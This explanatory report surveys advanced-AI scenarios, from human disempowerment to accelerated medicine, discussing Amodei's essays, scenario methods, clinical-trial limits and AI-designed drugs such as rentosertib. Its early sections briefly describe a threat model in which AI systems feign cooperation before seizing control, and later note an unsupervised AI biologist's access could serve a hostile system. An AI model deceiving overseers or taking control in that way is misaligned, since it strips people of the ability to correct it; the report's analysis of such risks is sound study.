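# Advanced AI: scenarios of human disempowerment and scenarios of large gains in health, science and poverty reduction

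## The two kinds of scenario and the words they use

Scenarios of advanced AI are detailed stories of what could happen once AI systems match or surpass people at most intellectual work. In some, doctors can treat most diseases, science moves many times faster and poverty falls. In others, people die out or live on without any influence over their own future. A few branch partway through and include both endings. Company executives, academics, independent forecasters and government offices have written these scenarios for different purposes.

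Hopeful and grim scenarios often assume the same technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagined a century of medical progress in a decade. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described how AI could bring takeover, mass killing or tyranny, and he defined the technology he was worried about by copying the definition from the earlier essay. Both scenarios depend on AI that does research better than people, so the difference between them cannot lie only in what the AI can do.

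### The technology

Amodei calls it powerful AI. He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, from biology to writing. It can do whatever a person can do at a computer, including ordering materials and giving instructions to staff. It can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies on the hardware used to train it. Each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in a team. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

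The numbers in that definition matter as much as the intelligence. One more brilliant biologist would not change medicine much, but a few million who never sleep might. The same is true of brilliant hackers. In the later essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when fifty million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world. They might have hostile aims of their own. If they follow orders, terrorists could hire them, or a dictator or a company could own them. Even if they trade peacefully, they might put most people out of work or change the world so quickly that it becomes unstable.

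Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every task. The line between it and powerful AI is blurred, because Amodei already describes powerful AI as better than the most capable humans at anything done through a screen. Superintelligence would exceed them by a wider margin. Some writers expect the gap between the two to close fast through an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces the phrase to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for European policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, describes how the process could fit years of advances into months. It might do that for medicine as well as for weapons, and it would certainly leave people less time to notice and correct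 mistakes.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Those goals need not be good. An AI system that does what a dictator intends is aligned in this sense, which is one reason alignment alone cannot determine which kind of scenario occurs.

### Disempowerment, extinction and unemployment

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's ability to steer the institutions and events that determine their future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered people as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

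There are three routes to human disempowerment. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control quickly, perhaps after a period of only seeming to cooperate. In gradual disempowerment, firms, governments and audiences replace people with AI step by step until human wishes no longer count for much, even though nobody has seized control. Living standards may rise in the meantime. In a concentration of power, a few people control the AI systems and use them to rule or ignore everybody else.

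Alignment matters differently for each route. A sudden takeover requires AI systems that pursue something their developers did not intend, while concentration of power works best with perfectly obedient systems. Gradual disempowerment could happen with either kind, and Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to stop it. They also use "alignment" for the degree to which whole economies and states give people what they want. An economy could be badly aligned in this sense even if every AI system in it did exactly what its owner asked. The two uses of the word cause a good deal of confusion among readers of these scenarios.

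*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes: human extinction; survivors who cannot rebuild a workable civilisation; and survivors, perhaps numerous and well off, who have lost their influence. A disaster that wrecked governments and killed billions would still fall short of extinction, because people live in scattered places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. A prediction of extinction therefore needs a separate argument for how AI would reach the survivors.

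The two authors also write the probabilities down, without putting numbers in. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused through AI, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of escaping all three given that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers worlds in which people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe. A risk estimate that counts only catastrophes therefore sets this term to zero without justification.

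For Sienicki and Sienicki, handing decisions to machines becomes disempowerment only when people also lose the means to take those decisions back. People delegate all the time while keeping such means. A claim that these means are gone forever needs more evidence than a claim that they are weak today.

Unemployment is also distinct from disempowerment. Someone who loses a job to AI may still have savings, a pension and a vote, and a society of such people could still govern itself. Whether mass unemployment would lead to disempowerment is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people influence governments and companies largely because they are needed as workers, in which case mass unemployment would be an early stage of disempowerment. If that influence rests on law and voting instead, mass unemployment would be a serious but ordinary political problem.

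### What a scenario can show

A detailed story can't be more probable than its least likely part, and it is nearly always less probable. If A and B both have to happen, the chance is P(A) × P(B given A), which is smaller than P(A) unless A makes B certain. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that the whole story comes true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

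Readers tend to find a detailed scenario more likely, because detail makes it easy to picture. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, which itself produces long scenarios, warns that people rate easily imagined events as more likely. It adds that writers can grow more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over, and that a best guess about the future may not be very likely. A scenario writer also has to choose a single path, while a forecaster can give a claim a probability, such as 38%.

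An ending can be more probable than any one story that leads to it, because its probability is the chance that at least one of those stories comes true. Many different stories could lead to human extinction, or to a cure for most cancers. A critic who refutes one step in a story weakens that story, but perhaps no others. Likewise, if an enthusiast's favourite path to a cure turns out to be blocked, other paths may still work.

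Scenarios are good at exposing assumptions. Suppose a politician proposes retraining workers displaced by AI, since retraining has helped before. The AI Futures Project would have him write down what happens next in a world where AI does all office work. If the workers move into manual and personal jobs, he has to consider whether there are enough of those jobs, and how soon automated researchers will solve robotics and AI will take the manual jobs too. The proposal may survive, but everyone can see what it depends on. The group found a gap in its own work the same way. While drafting a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the writers noticed that neither side could check on the other, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

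The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows that scenarios can be built without predicting which is most likely. For the first edition, in 2023, officials gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely. The 2026 edition keeps this approach but separates out job losses as a sixth uncertainty. It also leaves out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios.

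Comparisons between a scenario's alternative endings deserve some suspicion, because the endings may differ in more than one way. In one Centre for Future Generations scenario, AI progress stalls and the story then splits in two. In the calm ending, people get used to cheap and useful tools. In the chaotic ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards of a freely downloadable model, and hackers use the versions that then circulate. But a huge training run also succeeds in the chaotic ending and disappoints in the calm one. Since the technology differs along with the policy, comparing the endings doesn't isolate the effect of free downloads.

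Oldenburg and Papyshev argue more broadly that stories of doom and stories of abundance both present the technology's path as settled, and so narrow the choices that governments consider. Their evidence is a close reading of three manifestos, one each from people who fear extinction, want to speed AI up, or care most about present harms. This is enough to show that the texts are fatalistic, but it can't show that they changed any government's choices.

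The best-known scenarios also make different kinds of claim, so it is unfair to judge them all as prophecies. *AI 2027* is a forecast with two endings, a race that kills everyone and a slowdown that brings prosperity. The AI Futures Project calls it descriptive, but calls its sequel, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction", and finds it plausible enough to aim for. In his 2024 essay, Amodei makes a conditional forecast, guessing how fast life could improve "if everything goes right". His 2026 essay is a warning, and he says he is not trying to estimate how likely the dangers are. Kulveit and his co-authors also give a warning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, forecast that it will spread slowly and base policy recommendations on that forecast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how much risk the medical gains would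 justify, and his answer depends on the numbers and values used.

### The world the gains would start from

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Heart disease and stroke cause roughly a third of these deaths, and cancers about a sixth. Chronic lung disease, dementia, diabetes and lung infections cause much of the rest. In the poorest countries, infections and complications around birth still cause a large share of deaths. AI could only postpone these deaths, since someone who survives cancer at 60 later dies of something else. Medical gains are therefore better measured by the years of healthy life they add.

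The World Bank's *Poverty* page estimates that 811 million people, or one in ten worldwide, live in extreme poverty in 2026, down from around 2.3 billion in 1990. (The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* page gives 826 million for 2026, an estimate from before the Bank's September update.) Most of this drop happened without any help from AI, so a scenario cannot credit AI with every future fall in poverty. But the old trend may not continue by itself, since the UN Statistics Division expects poverty in 2030 to be much like today.

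### How far AI had come by late 2026

AI systems already do research work, but unevenly. By June 2026, according to the Government Office for Science, they could write working software from plain requests and outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions. The office also cites METR, which measures how long a software task AI can finish on its own, judged by the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours in February 2026, with early signs of tasks that take weeks. However, AI completes tasks of the measured length only about half the time, and success in software does not automatically carry over to a laboratory or a hospital. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in AI but also sees its development closely, reports that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to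 AI, and that models have begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems. AI systems remain unreliable on long tasks that require them to plan, use tools, notice changes and still finish correctly. In October 2026 Sienicki and Sienicki cautioned that a strong score on a reasoning test does not show that a system can do this, and that many catastrophe scenarios rest on abilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

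### Four questions

Experts disagree surprisingly little about such present facts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, and compared the optimists with the pessimists. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agree on the state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate many jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated among a few people and about values, such as how much stability is worth giving up for progress.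 The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of the field, but their disagreements suggest which questions to examine more closely.

So does a pair of stories from the Government Office for Science. In both of them AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In one, people stay involved in most work, countries agree on standards and the economy booms. In the other, firms push people out of most tasks and the profits largely go abroad. The officials designed the two to contrast, so the pair is no evidence about which is likelier. It does show that a statement about capability leaves most of the story open, and that one has to ask of any scenario:

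1. How capable does the AI become, and how fast?
2. Is it aligned, so that it pursues the goals its developers or users intend?
3. Who controls it?
4. Who receives the gains?

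## Amodei's 2024 scenario: a century of medical progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei assumes that powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", already exists, and asks what happens over the following five to ten years. In October 2024 he thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but his medical argument doesn't depend on the date because the five to ten years begin when the AI arrives. He predicts that biology and medicine would advance as far in that time as human scientists alone would have taken them in fifty to a hundred years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

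Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, and he offers the essay as a starting point for experts who could improve on it. He also has a commercial interest in whether AI speeds up medical progress. In the essay he worries that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI's benefits. Core Memory's *Pharma's Sputnik Moment* (2026) reports that his company, Anthropic, has since bought Coefficient Bio, a startup with fewer than ten employees and no laboratory, for $400 million in stock.

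### Where more intelligence stops helping

Amodei rejects two simple predictions about how fast AI would advance science. The first is that a superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem within days. He thinks physical limits rule this out, since someone still has to build the hardware and run the experiments. The second is that progress depends mostly on data and social habits, so smarter researchers would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, because he can think of hundreds of problems where a large group of very smart people would speed up progress.

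Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between the two. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same, and it shrinks when something else is scarce. For example, an air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei wants to ask about *marginal returns to intelligence* in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and over what period. Where it helps little, something else must be scarce, and he lists five candidates.

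Thinking harder doesn't change how fast cells divide or animals age, and many experiments can't begin until the previous one has produced a result. A lack of data may also limit progress. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator.

Some systems are too complex to predict well even with good data. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds only three days to the forecast. People also set limits, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, all of which work. The last limits are physical. Nothing travels faster than light,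 and computation needs some minimum energy for every bit it erases.

Of these factors, only the physical laws are permanent limits. A clever enough biologist might use cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on live animals, or help a government improve its clinical trial system. So Amodei expects the other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to find ways around many of them later. His forecast depends on how soon that happens.

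### From one great discovery a year to ten

Amodei envisions AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, invents instruments and runs a laboratory through robots or human staff, much as a professor directs graduate students. Biology is slow, complex and short of clean data. Many biologists have doubted that AI can speed it up, because AI can analyse their data but can't improve the data. Amodei replies that they are picturing only a tool for statistics.

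His argument for a tenfold speed-up goes roughly like this:

1. About one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.
2. A shortage of talented, creative researchers limits the rate of these discoveries more than money or the length of experiments does.
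3. Powerful AI would supply such researchers by the million.
4. The rate of major discoveries would therefore rise at least tenfold.
5. The rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries, so fifty to a hundred years of progress would fit into five to ten.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. To support it, Amodei points out that a tiny number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come years after they become possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects often began as small, cheap afterthoughts. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

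This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding researchers. A scientist with one famous result gets more money and better students, so a second success need not prove rare talent. Amodei's account of mRNA vaccines is also mixed evidence, because he blames their delay on other scientists' failure to support the work. More geniuses would fix this only if they also decided whose work got funded, or could do without the funding. CRISPR is better evidence for his view, because the relevant facts were in the literature for years before anyone connected them, and a system that has read the whole literature ought to be good at making such connections.

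Amodei's scenario is a tenfold speed-up. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. These views are consistent if there is a fixed delay before the first results, even though a thousand years in ten and a hundred in one are the same average speed. For example, if the first results take two years and progress then arrives at 125 years' worth per year, there would be no progress after one year and a thousand years of it after ten. Running more projects in parallel would raise the rate without shortening the delay.

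The same distinction explains how science can be fast even when experiments are slow. If a project spends a fifth of its time waiting for cells to grow, even infinitely fast thinking would make it only five times faster. But Amodei's scenario requires ten times as many discoveries per year, and these could come from running more projects, each still fairly slow. This fails only where discoveries depend on earlier ones. If each of ten discoveries requires the previous one and at least a year of experiments, the series will take at least ten years, however many geniuses work on it.

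Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. In the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objected that he seems to imagine AI staying slightly above the best humans for a decade, without arguing why it would stop there. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the extra intelligence will matter less and less as other factors limit progress. This is reasonable for medicine, but it gives no assurance about hacking or weapons design, where a smarter system may depend on far fewer slow experiments.

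### What he expects medicine to achieve

Amodei attaches different degrees of confidence to his predictions, which people who repeat them tend to leave out.

| Problem | What he expects | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Natural infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | "Not radical" after the last century's progress; fast-evolving hospital strains may hold out |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | "Possible"; some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
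| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a safer successor to CRISPR cures most of it in living people | Prevention is "likely", while the cure only "may" come |
| Alzheimer's | Fairly simple measures prevent it, once scientists understand the cause | "A good chance"; existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment | Most seem easier than cancer or Alzheimer's |
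| Ageing | Human lifespan doubles to about 150 years | "On trend", though nobody may be able to confirm it within the decade |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatments for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | "Probably", but he is no expert in psychiatric disease |

Amodei says that his list of physical predictions has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly be wrong in its details. Some of the supporting trends are also weaker than they look. Death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year, and Amodei concludes that human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths fall by 64% in fifty years and by 87% in a hundred. The 95% fall he predicts would take almost 150 years, so AI would have to deliver more than a century of progress at the current rate. Some of the past decline also came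 from people giving up smoking. The trend covers only deaths, but he predicts an equal fall in new cases.

The forecast for lifespan has the weakest support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and another doubling would bring it to 150. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and the next would require slowing ageing itself. Amodei acknowledges the difference but says he is willing to trust the trend. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Neither fact is much help in estimating how long it would take to do the same for people. He thinks the greatest need may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that improves only if ageing slows, because without it each experiment takes a lifetime.

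Amodei expects progress on the brain along four routes: new drugs and genetics, finer tools for recording and altering the activity of neurons, better theories of how networks of neurons compute, and improved therapy, perhaps with an AI coach. The theories might come partly from studying AI itself, since artificial neural networks are far easier to experiment on than animal brains. He mentions a mechanism that researchers discovered in AI systems and others later found in mice. He is "very uncertain" about conditions that involve the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. He does not expect minds to be uploaded to computers within the ten years.

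### Objections from the laboratory

Within weeks of the essay, Niko McCarty, a founding editor of the science publisher Asimov Press, replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024). McCarty shares Amodei's vision but thinks many of the obstacles in biology are physical, and that scientists must clear some of them before AI can be much use.

One obstacle is the time experiments take. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, a step in almost every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. The bacterium *E. coli*, which does much of the copying, divides every 20 minutes at best, and human cells divide about once a day. Experiments also fail for trivial reasons. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse and whose laboratory needed six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was spoiling a reaction. To find the cause,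 a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily residue.

McCarty answers much of this objection himself. Researchers could switch to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or find ways to copy genes without using organisms. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so a small improvement to a method they all use could save millions of hours a year. Amodei expects AI to invent tools of this kind. His forecast also relies on running many projects at once, so slow experiments weaken it less than they seem to.

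A few million AI biologists would greatly outnumber the people available to carry out their projects in the laboratory. In Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026), Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, says that no machine can yet reproduce the human hand. The article's author, who studied for a neuroscience PhD, expects it to be years, if not decades, before robots can handle a wriggling mouse pup. Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that AI would revolutionise robotics too, with perhaps another year or two of delay. Both timelines are guesses. If the slower one is right, a shortage of people to do laboratory work will limit how much research the AI biologists can complete.

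Lack of knowledge may be the more serious problem. Hundreds of the roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes in *E. coli*, the world's most studied microbe, still have no known function. According to McCarty, nobody can tell whether a given plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. Living things also have backups that hide what a part does. When scientists deleted an important gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40% died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

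AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is Amodei's main proof that AI can beat decades of human effort in biology. An article in Transformer explains that it was an unusually easy case because DeepMind had a huge, clean collection of protein structures to train on, it knew what form the answer should take, and scientists could check the results. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, with no comparable collection. The article adds that researchers can't follow a tumour cell as it evolves, because measuring what is inside a cell kills it. This is slightly overstated, since McCarty describes a technique, Live-seq, that extracts a tiny amount of a cell's contents and leaves the cell alive.

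The best answer may be one from a reader at Asimov Press, who argues that an AI as capable as the best researchers would, by definition, need no more data than they do, and might find much faster ways to collect it. This is a good reply to the claim that AI must wait for a gigantic dataset before it can help. It is weaker against the claim that crucial facts are missing, because human researchers lack those facts too, and they haven't cured cancer. Someone still has to take the measurements, even if an AI can work out which would be most useful.

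The substitutes for human patients are poor too. Saloni Dattani and Jacob Trefethen explain why in their podcast episode *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*. Animals often don't get the human form of a disease. Organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human cells, lack the connections to the rest of the body. A computer model of a cell would represent only one cell. Amodei hopes AI will build better substitutes, but he calls this only a possibility.

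History gives a rough test of whether better tools lead to more medicine. The price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Meanwhile, OpenAI (2026) estimates that drug development costs kept roughly doubling every nine years, or nearly a fivefold rise over two decades. Dattani and Trefethen call this pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law spelled backwards. So cheap sequencing, one of the discoveries on Amodei's list, did not make drugs cheaper to develop. Medicine may have already solved its easier problems, as Trefethen suggests. Or trials may be the problem, if most of the money is spent after discovery.

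### Whether trials could keep up

Amodei concedes that trials involve a lot of bureaucracy, but he blames much of their slowness on the drugs. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it does any good. The standard formula for a trial with two equal groups shows how much the size of the benefit matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

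n = 16 / d²

patients, where d is the benefit measured in standard deviations of the outcome. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group. A strong one with d = 1 needs 16.

Some drugs and vaccines have already moved through testing or approval unusually fast. In an early trial of AZT, the first HIV drug, 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug, and the researchers stopped the trial early. American regulators approved the cancer drug Gleevec before its final-stage trial had reported. Amodei's own example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which took nine months and, he thinks, should have taken about two. With good enough drugs, he expects the process to take about a year from start to finish.

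The COVID vaccines only partly support Amodei's argument. Dattani and Trefethen point out that volunteers were easy to find, infections were common, regulators reviewed data as it came in, and government money let companies run the stages of testing at the same time. A hepatitis C vaccine trial without these advantages enrolled people who inject drugs, many of whom were hard to keep in contact with, and took six years to show that the vaccine probably didn't work.

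Ruxandra Teslo, who has a PhD in genomics, criticizes Amodei more directly in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She says he confuses the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. Her example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an excellent animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. But better drug candidates are not enough to attract many companies. Only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because each trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

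Teslo gives strong evidence that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial, even when scientists can reliably pick good drugs. But Amodei's argument is about drugs that work far better than any scientists can now choose from. Osteoporosis trials are very large because fractures are infrequent and unpredictable, and researchers need enough of them to compare the two groups. The larger the share of fractures a drug prevents, the fewer patients they need. Suppose 2% of patients on existing treatment break a bone each year, and a new drug prevents every fracture. A one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group would show about 20 fractures on the existing treatment and none on the new drug.

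Safety testing is harder to speed up. If 1,000 people take a drug and none suffers a certain side effect, statisticians can rule out only a risk above about 3 in 1,000. That limit is the same however well the drug works, and finding a harm that takes ten years to appear means following patients for ten years. Someone dying of leukaemia may accept such risks, but a healthy 50-year-old taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's probably shouldn't. Amodei's case is therefore good for diseases that kill quickly, and much weaker for prevention and for ageing, where he makes some of his boldest predictions.

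Both sides would like better surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a blood marker that stand in for an outcome like survival. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research in which blood cancers, where regulators usually accept surrogates, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours, where regulators accept them about half the time. But scientists spent 12 years getting bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, mainly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. AI could help find new markers, but it would need data from human trials, which would run at today's speed. Teslo would start by making small early trials faster. In Australia, an ethics committee can approve most of these trials without a second review by the national regulator, and people in the industry told her that patients there start treatment about twice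 as soon as in the United States.

The same Asimov Press reader imagines AI testing drugs on simulated or laboratory-grown organs a hundred times faster than in people, with 99% certainty that the results carry over. Such tests could perhaps replace clinical trials, but to establish the 99% figure, scientists would have to compare many of the predictions with what happened to real patients. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) similarly argues that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is no evidence that a drug helps patients, but that American regulators can't force every AI-designed drug through the old procedure.

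### What the forecast takes for granted

Amodei assumes that the AI is safe to use. He mentions alignment only in passing, saying that an aligned AI wouldn't break the law or hurt people to finish its research, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". Yet his virtual biologist orders materials, gives instructions to staff and controls laboratory equipment. That access would also be useful to a hostile system, and he doesn't say who would supervise the virtual biologist's work.

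The scenario also depends on people getting the treatments. Amodei argues that medicine has a better record of reaching people than most technologies, since doctors generally use a drug once it exists, and he expects markets and voters in rich countries to bring prices down. For the poorest countries, he guesses that about half of the health benefits would arrive within five to ten years, and only with a huge effort. Culture can also limit access. McCarty describes a flood-resistant rice that some farmers in South Asia couldn't obtain at first because their neighbours wouldn't sell or trade seed to members of certain castes or communities.

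Amodei recommends that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI by securing the supply of chips, building AI quickly and keeping key equipment from its rivals. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that support it. He sees no strong reason to think that AI by itself favours democracy or peace, and says that their triumph is "perhaps not even likely". The medical forecast could still come true without that triumph, since a dictatorship could also use AI to cure cancer. But the plan is in tension with the assumption that AI will be safe, because a coalition hurrying to stay ahead has less time to check whether its systems are aligned.

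Amodei is least sure about work. He thinks people will keep their jobs for a while by doing whatever AI does badly or expensively. In the long run he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the present economy stops making sense. He suggests a universal basic income, or an economy of AI systems that hands out resources to people according to some rule derived from human values, though he doesn't say who would write the rule.

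## What AI has delivered in medicine and science so far

Nobody can test Amodei's scenario directly yet, because its timeline starts only when AI outperforms the best scientists in most fields. But weaker systems have been designing drugs for years and have recently begun to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. Their record gives some idea of which steps between a discovery and a treated patient get faster when AI does more of the intellectual work.

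### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs, for reasons doctors don't understand. About five million people have it, and they live three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a summary by Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Existing drugs, such as nintedanib and pirfenidone, can slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

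Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, used AI for the two choices that matter most at the start of a drug project. One is the target, the molecule in the body that the drug will act on. Insilico's program PandaOmics ranked possible targets and proposed an enzyme called TNIK. According to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, TNIK combines several of the signals that cause certain cells to produce scar tissue. Zuojun Xu, the doctor who leads the trials, says in a statement released by Insilico Medicine (2026) that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

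The company then used a second program, Chemistry42, to generate candidate molecules to block TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, each candidate had to form a hydrogen bond, a weak chemical attachment, with a particular spot on the enzyme's "hinge". The designers also added a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket nearby. A molecule lodged there keeps the enzyme from passing on its signals.

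In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Feng Ren and colleagues at Insilico report taking about 18 months to get from the target to a compound worth preparing for human trials. They then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* puts the company's average time from target to such a compound at 13 months, compared with two and a half to four years for the industry. The comparison is the company's own and covers only the work before human trials.

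In the phase 2a trial, an early test in patients, Xu's team randomly assigned 71 people in China to 12 weeks of either the drug, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, or a placebo. Participants continued their standard treatment. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on the drug as on the placebo, and the rarer ones included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

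The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo. Lung function normally only declines with this disease, so any rise is encouraging.

With about 18 patients in each group, however, luck could explain much of the difference. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true averages reasonably compatible with the data. They run from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. The averages are 118.7 ml apart, and a rough margin of error for that gap is

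√(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 ml,

where 87.5 and 95.9 are half the widths of the two intervals. So the true effect could be anything from a slight harm to a gain of about 250 ml. The headline figure also comes from one of three dosing schedules, and the best of three small groups will often look good by chance.

The trial lasted twelve weeks, which is short for a disease that takes years to kill. Its data on patients' quality of life were inconclusive, and the researchers called for larger and longer trials.

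A phase 3 trial of rentosertib has now begun, and doctors gave the first patient a dose in September 2026. The plan is to compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that 47 Chinese centres will take part and that the main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. If half the patients get the placebo, the formula for trial size in the previous section implies that the researchers could reliably detect a benefit as small as about 0.3 standard deviations. In the phase 2a trial, the benefit had to be about three times as large to be reliably detected.

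Insilico skipped phase 2b in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Companies often use this mid-sized trial to settle the dose. Skipping it saves time, but if the dose is wrong, the company will find out in the much more expensive phase 3 trial. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", which means 2029 or 2030. In April 2026, Chinese regulators cleared an inhaled version for a first safety trial, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026).

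### Whether regulators have approved an AI drug

By autumn 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment owned by the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

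Zasocitinib has better clinical evidence than rentosertib. It beat Sotyktu, an approved drug from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). But both drugs block the same enzyme, TYK2, so the trial is evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, not that AI can find new targets. Calling zasocitinib an AI drug is also contentious, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

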